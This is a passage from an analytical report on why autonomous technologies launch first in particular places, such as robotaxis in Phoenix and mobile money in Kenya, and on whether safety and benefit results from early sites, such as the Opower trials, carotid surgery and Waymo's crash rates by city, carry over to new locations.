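Washington, D.C., has a clear rule against driverless operation but no procedure for companies to get permission for it. By December 2025, Waymo had been testing there for more than a year with a person at the wheel. A bill to allow driverless cars had stalled because the committee chairman was waiting for an overdue safety study, according to Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025). In July 2026 the council held a hearing on a bill that would create a route to commercial service, but Fischer and Reinstein (2026) noted that the city still allowed only testing with an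 operator aboard. Even if the bill passed, residents could not ride in a robotaxi until at least 2028, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026).

A lack of rules can leave companies free to operate or unsure whether they may. Wyoming does not regulate self-driving cars and only encourages companies to notify officials before they arrive. It is also the least populous state, so a robotaxi company has little reason to go there. In Kenya, doubt about the law led Safaricom to seek its letter from the central bank. Arizona's orders also gave companies written official support. Explicit backing may therefore matter more than the absence of restrictions.

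Rules can also affect which company comes first. A New Jersey bill would require cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, which would exclude Tesla's camera-only robotaxis, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026).

### Lead markets

Research on lead markets emphasises customers and costs more than permission. In *Lead Markets*, Beise defines a lead market as the first country to adopt a design that other countries later adopt. France adopted Minitel, an online service, in the early 1980s, but it was not a lead market because few other countries followed, and France eventually switched to the internet.

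Beise identifies five advantages that can make a country a lead market:

- **Demand:** the country is ahead of a trend, such as rising incomes, that will later reach others.
- **Price:** the product becomes cheap there first, often because the local market is large.
- **Transfer:** people abroad see the product working and become more willing to try it.
- **Export:** local conditions resemble those elsewhere, or local firms design with foreign customers in mind.
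- **Market structure:** competing firms try more designs and push down costs.

The fax machine illustrates several of these. The first version appeared in 1843, but the mass market emerged in Japan in the early 1980s. Competition among Japanese manufacturers then cut the cost thirty-fold by 1992, and the machine spread to the United States and Europe.

The theory helps explain why so many developers launched away from home, since the country that invents something is often not the first to use it widely. It also partly fits Kenya. Kenya led other countries with few banks, including Tanzania and Uganda, but not richer countries, where people already had bank cards and had less reason to switch.

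Phoenix fits Beise's account less well. Beise expects designs to spread most easily from places whose conditions are near the middle of the international range, but robotaxi companies looked for weather that was among the easiest to drive in.

The theory also has a gap for regulated technologies. Beise assumes that once a technology exists, whether people can get it locally depends mostly on local demand. That is reasonable for personal computers, but a company with an AI that prescribes drugs may have many willing customers and no legal way to serve them.

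### Competition between governments

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a location because its rules are lighter. Drive.ai, a start-up based in Silicon Valley, deployed its first self-driving vans in Texas because of the state's favourable regulations, according to Axios' *States are sewing a patchwork of AV regulations*. The magazine *Governing* reported that companies tended to look for "the path of least resistance to commercialization". Governments may respond by competing to relax their rules, which is often called a race to the bottom. Allen feared that sandboxes could lead to the same competition.

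Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, reviewed research on regulatory races in labour, environmental, corporate and financial regulation. They argue that a race occurs only if firms move because of differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only rarely. More often, local politics produces different rules in different places. When rules do converge, it is usually because governments have copied each other or agreed to harmonise.

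Arizona met both conditions in 2016, when Uber moved its test cars there from California. PYMNTS's *Why Does Arizona Get All Those Self-Driving Tests?* attributes the state's early prominence more to rivalry with California than to weather or roads, citing local reporters and other observers. This explanation fits Uber's move better than Waymo's choice of Phoenix.

But California didn't drop its permit requirement in response, and Texas has added one. Elsewhere, local politics has often kept robotaxis out. Axios lists seven states where self-driving bills have failed, and reports that unions worried about drivers' jobs have helped defeat bills in many states. This looks more like the varied pattern Carruthers and Lamoreaux describe than a race to the bottom.

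*The Race to the Middle* (2025), a law review article, argues that states tend to converge on moderate rules, partly because companies want familiar systems and partly because mainstream rules are less likely to provoke federal intervention.

Governments can also compete by being strict, because a firm may accept tough rules that make investors or customers trust it. *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2020) examined where American firms chose to incorporate between 1995 and 2013. Most firms disliked laws that protected managers from takeovers and liability, and the paper estimated that Delaware would lose significant market share and revenue if it adopted such laws. Small firms had different preferences, which explained Nevada's growing popularity.

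A race to earn trust is plausible for financial services, and it fits the finding that firms in the UK sandbox raised more money. Such a race would protect people less well from robotaxis. Unlike investors, who can avoid a badly governed company, pedestrians can't choose which test cars are on the road.

### Studies of where services launch and grow

Robotaxis have reached few cities, so statistics on other services are more useful. *Transportation Technology and Gentrification* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2024) studied the arrival of Uber and Lyft's human-driven services in American metropolitan areas. Its main subject was housing, but it first had to establish why the services reached some areas before others. It found that population mainly determined entry and local economic trends were unrelated to it.

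Robotaxi companies started in Phoenix before New York, even though New York has more people, so population alone did not decide where they went first. In 2019 Toews called New York's regulation "downright hostile", and the city's streets are among the hardest to drive. Human drivers could already handle those streets, which may be one reason population explains where ride-hailing started better than it explains where robotaxis did.

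Evans and Pirchio studied mobile money in 22 developing countries and, unlike most accounts of first deployments, deliberately included failures. Mobile money grew explosively in eight countries, grew weakly in three and failed in eight, and it was too early to classify the other three. Regulation was relatively light in seven of the eight countries with explosive growth and relatively heavy in seven of the eight where mobile money failed. Heavy regulation usually meant that banks had to run the service, often with strict identity checks and limits on who could be an agent. Bangladesh required banks to lead and still had explosive growth.

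If regulation were unrelated to success, a split at least this lopsided in favour of light rules would occur only about once in 200 times, so chance is not the main problem. This calculation treats the 16 countries, eight lightly and eight heavily regulated, as independent.

The main problem with crediting light regulation is that the countries where mobile money succeeded were also poorer. Their median income per person was $1,007, against $2,296 in the countries where it failed, and they had limited banking and transport. Evans and Pirchio acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of poor infrastructure from that of light regulation. The government of a country with few banks may be more willing to try light rules because it has less to lose.

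Timing also makes the result harder to interpret. For Kenya, the study lists regulations from 2013, six years after M-Pesa launched, so the government may have kept its rules light because the service was popular. And the study measures whether a service grew, not why a company launched it in one country before another.

Local conditions may also influence which laws are passed. Alnajjar, Ozbay and Iftekhar (2023) used data from 29 American urban areas between 2011 and 2018 to examine which characteristics, such as congestion and miles driven, were associated with the adoption of self-driving laws. If these characteristics also influence where companies deploy, simply comparing places with and without such laws will overstate how much the laws attract self-driving cars.

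### How far can the causes be ranked?

Four launches are too few to separate this many causes. Phoenix had sunshine, simple roads, a large population and an eager governor, so an explanation that left out any one of them would still fit. There is more evidence on mobile money, but VoxDev's *Mobile Money* also concludes that it is hard to establish why it succeeded in some countries and not others.

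The best-supported conclusion is that permission limits which places can get a service early. This is partly true by definition, but the delay to paid driverless rides in California and the stalemate in Washington, D.C., show that it matters in practice. Permission alone does not bring a service quickly, as Nevada and Florida show.

No single ranking of rules, demand and infrastructure fits all four technologies. For robotaxis, market size and ease of operation probably matter most after legal permission, but their place in the ranking is less certain because it relies heavily on what companies and people close to the industry have said about their choices. For software such as Doctronic's, physical conditions hardly matter, and the availability of an exemption seems to have decided the location.

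The role of demand is harder to judge. It was central to mobile money in Kenya and important in Rwanda, but many places with similar needs had to wait. The influence of individual officials is even harder to judge, because histories of first deployments rarely mention officials who courted companies without success or whose states got a service late.

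## When does evidence from the first places hold elsewhere?

Permission, market size and easy operating conditions help decide where a technology starts. Some of these also affect how well it works, so results from the first places may not hold in later ones. Economists have studied this problem in job training, small loan and energy-saving programmes, which typically start in a few towns before someone decides whether to fund them everywhere. They have worked out what must be true for a result to hold elsewhere, and in a few cases have checked whether it did.

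Most of this research measures average benefits, such as how much electricity a household saves. The same reasoning applies to accidents, but rare failures are much harder to predict from early results.

### Two conditions

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) calls the places that have results "sample sites" and the places awaiting a decision "target sites". A result from the sample sites holds at the target sites if the measurements at the sample sites are sound and two further conditions are met.

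External unconfoundedness means that no unmeasured difference between the early and later sites changes the technology's effect. Suppose delivery drones do well at hospitals where the wind is light and staff always clear the landing area first. An analyst with wind records can adjust for the wind. But if nobody recorded what the staff did, the analyst will overestimate how well the drones will do at a hospital where staff are busier.

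External overlap means that the early sites contain every relevant condition found at the later ones, though the proportions can differ. Results from a town with ten snowy days a year can help predict results in a town with sixty, but no amount of data from a town without snow can. Waymo's published record covers cities with no appreciable snowfall, so it lacks external overlap with a snowy city.

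The first condition concerns the difference the technology makes to risk, not the overall level of risk. It can hold even if roads in a new city are more dangerous for everyone, as long as the gap in risk between machines and human drivers in each set of conditions is the same as in the first city.

The number of early sites also matters. To predict from one site to another, an analyst has to assume that the effect is identical at both after allowing for measured differences, which Allcott thinks is rarely plausible. With many early sites, individual sites can differ as long as the differences average out, as they would if someone had picked a large number of early sites at random. If sites go first for reasons linked to how well the technology works there, the differences don't average out. The result is site selection bias, which can make predictions for other sites wrong even when all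 the measurements at the early sites are correct.

### Reweighting the early results

When both conditions hold, one can predict the average effect at the later sites from early data alone. Allcott's formula, adapted from earlier work on job training, is:

E[τ | D = 0] = E[ E(Y | T = 1, D = 1, X) − E(Y | T = 0, D = 1, X) | D = 0 ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- E is an average, and the vertical bar means "among cases where".
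- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the effect on one person or household, which is the outcome with the technology minus the outcome without it.
- D is 1 for an early site and 0 for a later one, so the left-hand side is the average effect at the later sites.
- Y is the measured outcome, such as electricity use or the number of failures.
- T is 1 for those who received the technology and 0 for those who did not.
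- X stands for the measured conditions, such as weather, income or type of road.

For each set of conditions X, the two inner averages compare early-site outcomes with and without the technology. The outer average weights each comparison by how common those conditions are at the later sites.

Predicting how often a machine will fail, without comparing it with people, doesn't require the second inner average. The predicted failure rate is the sum of the machine's failure rates in each condition at the early site, each weighted by that condition's share of use at the later site.

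### Storms at two sites

A hypothetical vehicle fails once in every 10 million miles in ordinary conditions and once in every 10,000 miles in storms. The vehicle and its software are the same at both sites.

| | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles driven in storms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Ordinary failures per million miles | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Storm failures per million miles | 0.01 | 1.00 |
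| All failures per million miles | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Share of failures that happen in storms | 9 percent | 91 percent |

The failure rate rises tenfold. Anyone who knew the two rates could have predicted this with the formula, but the first site provides very little information about the storm rate. Ten million miles there include only 1,000 storm miles, over which the expected number of failures is 0.1, so the chance of seeing no storm failures is about 90 percent.

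The company's record would then probably contain about one failure, on a dry day. An analyst who reweighted that record would enter zero for the storm failure rate. The analyst would therefore predict just under 0.10 failures per million miles at the second site, slightly fewer than at the first, when the true figure is 1.10.

Strictly speaking, both of Allcott's conditions hold here, since the first site has storms and a storm mile is equally dangerous at both sites. But overlap guarantees only that some relevant data could exist. To measure the risk from a rare hazard, the early sites also need enough exposure to it.

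### What a record without failures can rule out

When a record contains no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could be. After n independent trials without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3.

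In the storm example, 1,000 storm miles without a failure show only that the vehicle probably fails fewer than three times per 1,000 storm miles. That limit is 30 times the true rate. If the vehicle failed at that limit, it would have 30 storm failures per million miles driven at the second site.

Applied to the whole record instead, the rule gives 95 percent confidence only for the mix of conditions in which the vehicle drove. The vehicle has about a one in three chance of completing all 10 million miles at the first site without failing. The rule would then put the failure rate below 0.3 per million miles. That is correct for the first site, where the true rate is 0.11, but the rate at the second site is nearly four times that limit.

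The company would need about 30,000 storm miles without a failure to rule out a storm failure rate as high as one per 10,000 miles. Collecting them would take 300 million miles of total driving at the first site and 3 million at the second. These figures assume that the storm miles are independent. If most of them came from one week, with the same flooded roads and the same fleet, they would be much weaker evidence.

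### The first ten Opower sites

Researchers can rarely check a prediction from early sites against later results, because that takes many sites that ran the same programme and measured it well. Opower, an American company, provided such a case. Electric utilities hired it to mail households a report that compared their electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggested ways to save. Nearly every utility withheld the reports from a random group of households, so researchers could measure the effect properly. By February 2013 there had been 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million households and 58 utilities.

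Prediction should have been fairly easy here, because the reports were much the same everywhere and only about 0.6 percent of households that received them opted out in the first year. Gechter (2019), in *Meta-Analysis and External Validity*, describes these conditions as a best case for this kind of test.

Allcott used detailed records on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict average savings at the next 101. The early households cut their electricity use by about 1.7 percent. The later sites averaged savings of 1.26 percent, after a small correction for how often the reports went out.

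He tried two standard ways of adjusting for differences between the households. One reweighted the early households so that their average characteristics matched those at the later sites, and its prediction was 0.41 percentage points too high. The other assumed that savings changed linearly with each characteristic, and its prediction was 0.66 points too high.

The second method's prediction was less accurate than the unadjusted early average. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and they made up 36 percent of homes at the later sites but 12 percent at the early ones. The method therefore predicted larger savings at the later sites, but savings there were smaller. Allcott's separate predictions for each later site were not positively correlated with the results.

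The early trials correctly showed that the reports save electricity, and the later households saved only about a quarter less. But for a national programme, the errors would have overstated first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million. According to a World Bank blog post on an earlier draft of the study, the gap was large enough to affect whether the programme was worth its cost.

Before Opower's trials, researchers hung similar comparisons of household energy use on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The energy savings there were three to six times those at Opower's first ten sites.

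### Why the early sites did better

Some of the bias came from deliberate choices within each utility. Utilities often began with the customers who used the most electricity, because they had the most to cut, and added others later. On average, each new group saved 0.091 percentage points less than the one before it at the same utility.

Differences between utilities also mattered. Utilities with richer, more environmentally minded customers were more likely to sign up early, and those customers responded more strongly to the reports. For-profit utilities tended to wait until others had shown the programme worked, or until governments required more energy saving. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they gave less attention to what the utility sent them.

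Hardly anyone seems to have planned the differences between utilities. Opower's founders talked to between 50 and 100 utilities to get their first ten, and neither side knew how much the effects would vary. Site selection bias can therefore arise without anyone picking flattering sites, if one characteristic, such as concern for the environment, makes a place both quicker to join and more responsive.

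The measured characteristics of the utilities explained just under a third of the decline in savings between earlier and later sites. The rest of the decline suggests that the sites also differed in unmeasured ways, so external unconfoundedness probably failed. Overlap was also poor. 61 of the 101 later sites had a combination of size, ownership and other site-level characteristics outside the range of the first ten, and Allcott's predictions were less accurate for those 61.

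Adding more early sites helped little. Allcott averaged the results from the sites in the order they joined. Until only the last 10 to 30 sites were missing, this average was a worse guide to the full set than an average of the same number of randomly chosen sites would have been. Adjusting for the characteristics of the utilities was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and few autonomous technologies have that many independent early sites.

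Starting with the most responsive customers makes sense when money is limited or nobody knows whether a programme will work, and Allcott doesn't conclude that Opower or the utilities behaved badly. He also doesn't think people should ignore early trials. In tests among the first ten sites, randomised results from other sites predicted a site's effect with smaller errors than non-randomised estimates from the site itself. A city that discounts a biased but careful record from elsewhere may have no better evidence to use.

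Early trials can also understate how well a programme would work elsewhere. Gechter describes a "substitution bias", which occurs when the places able to run a trial already have many other social programmes, so a new one adds little. A medical AI might similarly look less useful in a city with plenty of doctors than it would in a remote town. Gechter contrasts this with "gold plating", in which organisations agree to a trial because their programme is especially good, and he thinks the Opower results look like this. Knowing that the early sites were unusual is therefore not enough to tell whether their results overstate or understate the benefit elsewhere.

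### The carotid surgery trials

Surgery is a closer comparison to accidents than electricity savings are, because the treatment itself can kill. In a carotid endarterectomy, a surgeon removes deposits from a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent a stroke. Some patients die during or soon after the operation, so it is worthwhile only if the strokes it prevents outweigh that risk.

Two large trials in the 1990s found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But hospitals and surgeons could take part only if they had experience of the procedure and low death rates. Wennberg and colleagues (1998) later examined 113,300 of these operations on Medicare patients. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death at hospitals that had taken part in the trials compared with other hospitals as follows:

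- It was 15 percent lower than at other hospitals that performed the operation often.
- It was 25 percent lower than at hospitals that performed an average number.
- It was 43 percent lower than at hospitals that performed few, where about 2.5 percent of patients died.

The first difference is barely distinguishable from chance, since its margin of error runs from 0 to 31 percent. The other two are clearer, and the steady rise in deaths from the trial hospitals to those with the least practice is hard to dismiss as chance.

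The choice of hospital was only part of the problem, because even at the trial hospitals, Medicare patients died considerably more often than patients in the trials had. Presumably the trials had also selected the best surgeons at each hospital, or patients who were better able to survive surgery. Allcott reports that drugs might have been better than the operation for some patients and hospitals.

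The trials had tested the operation together with unusually skilled surgeons. Doctors elsewhere adopted the operation, but they couldn't adopt the surgeons.

This pattern probably extends beyond one operation. Allcott compared American hospitals that had hosted clinical trials with those that never had. The hosts were larger, performed more surgery and had more advanced technology, and fewer of their patients died from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They did worse on some other measures, including hospital-acquired conditions, possibly because they treat sicker people.

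### Policy trials in China

Unlike Opower, a private company dealing with dozens of independent utilities, a national government can choose its own trial sites, but this doesn't guarantee that the results will hold elsewhere. Since the 1980s, China's government has tested policies, from carbon trading to catastrophe insurance for farmers, in selected places before adopting them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) found that most of these trials took place in favourable sites, that local politicians put in extra effort while the trials lasted, and that the central government didn't fully take this into account.

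In the working-paper version, Wang and Yang (2021) use 19,812 government documents to compile a database of 633 trials that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. More than 80 percent of the trials took place in areas that were economically better off than those left out, although the agency that oversees many of the most important trials recommends a representative sample.

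There can be good reasons to begin in a richer place, such as a more capable local administration. Wang and Yang found that such reasons did not fully justify the pattern of starting in richer places, and attributed nearly half of it to politics. Local politicians' promotion prospects affected whether their areas took part, and political connections affected which places ministers chose.

During a trial, local governments spent almost 5 percent more on the policy area being tested. The increase was larger where politicians had stronger hopes of promotion, and it did not happen when the policy went national. A trial with extra money and attention tests a better-resourced policy than the one other cities will get, and choosing more typical cities for the trials would not have solved this problem.

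Autonomous technologies may have the same problem. A company that sends its best engineers to its first city, or answers every call for help there within seconds, might not do the same in its fortieth. In Allcott's terms, a "site" includes how people carry out the programme as well as where.

To see whether Beijing corrected for these distortions, Wang and Yang looked at events unrelated to the policy that changed a trial's results, such as a local government receiving unexpected income from land. Beijing should have discounted the better results that followed, but policies that had benefited from such windfalls were more likely to become national. So were policies tested in better-off places. After a policy went national, it helped places that resembled the trial sites substantially more than it helped others.

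These findings are troubling because the central government had more information and more control over site selection than most regulators will ever have. A city council considering robotaxis, for example, usually depends on figures from a company that chose its own sites.

### Studies that found less bias

Other evidence suggests that early sites are sometimes more representative. Wang and Yang report that Gechter and Meager (2021) found only limited site selection bias in experiments with microcredit (very small loans) and with cash payments to poor families that meet certain conditions. Two research networks that specialise in randomised trials, the Jameel Poverty Action Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action, initiated those experiments.

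In *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, Meager (2019) combined seven microcredit trials from different places. She estimated that about 60 percent of the apparent variation between their results was sampling noise. The remaining differences were moderate, and she concluded that the results carried over reasonably well between places.

The microfinance lenders that work with researchers are far from typical. Allcott examined a global database of 1,903 lenders and found that only about 2 percent had been partners in randomised trials. These partners differed from the rest on six of the eight characteristics he compared. For example, they were older and larger, and made smaller loans. But a difference between sites causes bias only if it changes the effect. Meager found that microcredit's average effect on businesses and household spending was probably not transformative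 and might be negligible. If loans do little almost anywhere, the choice of lender can't distort the average much.

However, Allcott's problem can also arise with microcredit. In one Moroccan trial, the effect on profits varied between villages. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses that trial to recreate the problem by favouring villages with more market potential.

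American state laws provide a different kind of evidence. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined 602 policies that states adopted from the 1950s onwards. Neither population nor income predicted which states adopted policies first, even though large, rich states can better afford to develop new laws. California ranked first, but Florida and Texas were in the middle and Connecticut, a much smaller state, was near the top. The share of people living in cities was the only demographic or economic factor that predicted which states went first, although since 1990 Republican and Democratic states have each been more likely to introduce laws that suit their own side.

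This is reassuring about which states go first, but it doesn't show that the laws worked equally well in the states that followed. DellaVigna and Kim had no measure of effectiveness for most of the policies. They also found that since 2000, states have tended to adopt policies from states controlled by the same party, and party control is a poor guide to whether a law suits local needs.

The incentives of whoever picks the sites may explain part of the contrast between these studies. An ambitious Chinese official gains from a successful trial, whereas research networks have more reason to want an accurate answer, even if they too need willing partners. A technology company choosing its first city is more like the official, because it needs the launch to go well. Robotaxi companies have openly looked for dry weather and simple streets. The contrary studies show that bias can be small, but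 they give little reason to assume so when a company picks the site.

### Average benefits and rare failures

Nearly all of these studies measure averages across households or borrowers, so a small group that the early sites missed can't change the result much. If 1 percent of households were of a kind not included in any Opower trial, and they saved only 0.5 percent, as households at the worst site did, the overall saving would fall from 1.31 percent to about 1.30 percent.

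In the storm example, 1 percent of the miles at the second site cause 91 percent of the failures, so a prediction can be right about the other 99 percent of the miles and still be wrong about the overall failure rate by a factor of ten. By comparison, the largest percentage saving across all 111 Opower trials was only about five times the smallest.

Rare failures also make it harder to notice that sites differ. A typical Opower trial had tens of thousands of households, enough to measure savings to within a few tenths of a percentage point, so researchers could tell that savings differed between sites. In an older evaluation of American job training, only 16 of the 200 training centres approached agreed to take part, so economists suspected that the results were unrepresentative. But the sites averaged 270 people each, too few for researchers to rule out that the training had the same effect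 everywhere.

A safety record with one or two serious failures per city is even weaker evidence. If an analysis finds no significant difference between cities, there may have been too few failures to detect one. Meager's finding that much of the variation between trials was noise can't be carried over to accidents, because with so few failures, noise can hide a real difference between cities as well as create a false one.

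The comparison group is usually worse too. Opower's trials compared households with similar ones at the same site that had been randomly left out. First deployments of autonomous machines seldom have a randomised control group, so the machine is compared with a human benchmark built from other records. The formula requires outcomes without the technology in each set of conditions, so evaluators need to know how often people fail in storms as well as how often the machine does. If early sites have few storms, the estimate for people may be nearly as uncertain as the estimate for the machine.

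A long record from easy places can be good evidence about easy conditions elsewhere. In the example, the failure rate on ordinary miles is the same at both sites, and 10 million miles provide at least a rough estimate of it. But the company has to report exposure and failures separately for each condition, because a single combined rate doesn't show how the system performed in each, which a later city would need to know.

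The company will also detect a higher failure rate much faster at the second site than at the first. If the first site's rate had carried over, the chance of three or more failures in 3 million miles at the second site would be about 0.5 percent. At the true rate, it is about 64 percent. Those 3 million miles include 30,000 storm miles, three times as many as another 100 million miles at the first site would provide.

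## Does the robotaxi safety record carry over to new cities?

Robotaxis are the best test so far of whether a machine's safety record holds in new places, because Waymo publishes crash rates for five cities. In all five, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That is a good sign for a sixth city with similar streets and weather. But the published comparison excludes freeways. It also omits several of the failures behind the 2025 and 2026 recalls, because the cars didn't hit anyone in those cases.

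### Counting crashes

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report their crashes to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. A robotaxi can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its braking contributes to a collision between two other cars. The company must report the crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so switching the system off just before impact doesn't avoid a report.

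The company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It reports less serious crashes monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

Gaps in the order make it harder to apply the results to other cities. It doesn't require companies to report mileage, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether the car was within its approved operating conditions at the time of a crash. The order covers only crashes, so if a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus and hits nothing, the company doesn't have to file a report under it, although NHTSA can still investigate.

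Before June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers don't call the police about a scrape like that, and they often don't report more serious crashes either. A fair comparison has to remove minor incidents from the robotaxi count or add missing crashes to the human one.

### Two ways to build the comparison

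In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, removed minor incidents from the federal data. The researchers began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, that were not really crashes, or in which a person was driving, which left 736. They then read the description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police.

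They decided that 159 crashes definitely or possibly met that standard. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, and in 64 of those the Waymo car had no human driver. The researchers compared those 64 crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles, with police records covering about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. They left out freeways, where Waymo had no driverless service at the time.

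This method depends on judgement, and many of the descriptions were vague or partly redacted. As a check, the researchers looked for signs that the police had been involved. They found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had judged clearly reportable and 16 percent of those they had judged not reportable, so their judgements were at least sensible.

Waymo instead adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count. It assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so it counts every 68 in police records as 100, which raises the human benchmark by about 47 percent. Waymo acknowledges that the unreported share may vary from city to city, which a single national estimate can't reflect.

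Waymo's adjustment for the streets where its cars drive can also change the result considerably. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If people do 20 percent of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving in the centre should instead be compared with a human rate of 4.8. If the fleet had one injury crash per million miles, its rate would be 64 percent lower than the city average but 79 percent lower than that of people driving on the same mix of streets.

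The adjusted figure is fairer, but the traffic data limit its accuracy. Waymo has only annual averages for human mileage, so it can't adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Another choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash, but both drivers contributed miles to the total. Nationally, there are about 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it uses the crashed-vehicle rate for comparison. Using the crash rate instead would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

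### Results by city

The IIHS figures below cover all crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's figures, which run to June 2026, cover crashes with a reported injury. Both sets of figures include only driverless miles.

| City | IIHS: million miles | IIHS: crash rate against humans | Waymo: million miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo: injury rate against humans |
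|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | −76% | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | −71% | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | −35% | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Austin | 0.6 | +4% | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | none | none | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 50.0 | −68% | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The IIHS result for Austin shows how little we can learn from an early record. It is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true crash rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 87 percent below the human rate to almost four times as high. After 21 million miles, Waymo reports an injury crash rate in Austin 84 percent below the benchmark.

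A good safety record in a new city can be equally weak evidence. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of having none. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles anywhere to show a difference in deaths.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls the overall results encouraging, but its study warns that they may not apply to future locations or to other companies, which don't publish enough mileage data for a similar comparison.

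### Why San Francisco ranks so differently

San Francisco has the smallest improvement of the three main cities in the IIHS study but the largest in Waymo's figures, partly because the two sets of figures measure different things. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in the IIHS data is 81 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, about 76 percent below in San Francisco and about 77 percent below in Los Angeles. The large difference between cities disappears, although these percentages are based on only seven, five and two Waymo crashes, respectively.

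Police records may also make human drivers in the San Francisco area look safer than they are. More than half of the recorded human crashes there involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage is $300, while California's is $1,000, so the Phoenix records probably include more minor crashes. Leaving out minor crashes lowers the human total in San Francisco and makes Waymo's improvement over human drivers look smaller.

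The choice of area matters even more. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers across the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, although the robotaxis drove mostly in the city. They put the rate for human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71, more than five times as high.

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost the entire difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco it accounts for less than half as much as the remaining factor of about 3.6, which probably comes mostly from comparing Waymo with people on the city's own dense streets instead of across the region. (The studies also cover different years.)

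Waymo's narrower comparison is more relevant to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver for a trip across San Francisco. But the 90 percent figure then depends heavily on how well the company has adjusted the benchmark. The IIHS researchers used the wider area because it is easy to define and apply in many cities. Both comparisons show that robotaxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and they differ only in the size of the improvement.

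Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody inside, which left fewer people to be hurt. Empty cars don't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because crashes that inflate an airbag in any vehicle are also 82 percent below the benchmark. But the injury rate could change in a city where the cars are empty for a different share of the time.

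### Predicting the next city

Waymo's highest injury rate among the five cities, 0.86 per million miles in Los Angeles, is about 1.7 times its lowest, 0.52 in Austin. The highest human benchmark is 3.4 times the lowest. If Waymo's true rate were the same in all five cities, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed in its rates nearly one time in five.

This leaves two simple ways to predict the rate in a new city. Suppose human drivers there have 3.0 injury crashes per million miles on the streets that Waymo will use:

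- **The rate carries over.** Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its current average. That would be 78 percent below the human rate.
- **The percentage carries over.** Waymo stays 82 percent below the human rate, which gives 0.54 crashes per million miles.

The predictions are close because 3.0 is near the average benchmark. Over 10 million miles, the first method predicts about seven crashes and the second about five, so the actual count might not show which method was better. The predictions differ much more in unusually safe or dangerous cities. With a human benchmark of 1.0, the first method predicts 0.67 crashes per million miles, only a third below the human rate, while the second predicts 0.18. With a benchmark of 7.0, the second predicts 1.25, nearly twice as many as the first.

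Carrying over the rate fits four of the five existing cities, all but Austin, better than carrying over the percentage reduction. A city with safe human drivers should therefore be wary of a promise of 82 percent fewer injury crashes. Applying the individual cities' rates to the new city gives a range of 0.52 to 0.86, while applying their percentage reductions gives a much wider range of 0.30 to 1.04.

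There is still reason to expect Waymo's rate to rise somewhat where people drive badly. In the IIHS study, researchers judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 driverless crashes. If other drivers cause most of the crashes, their behaviour should affect Waymo's rate. Atlanta's figure of 0.81 is consistent with this, but is based on only about seven crashes.

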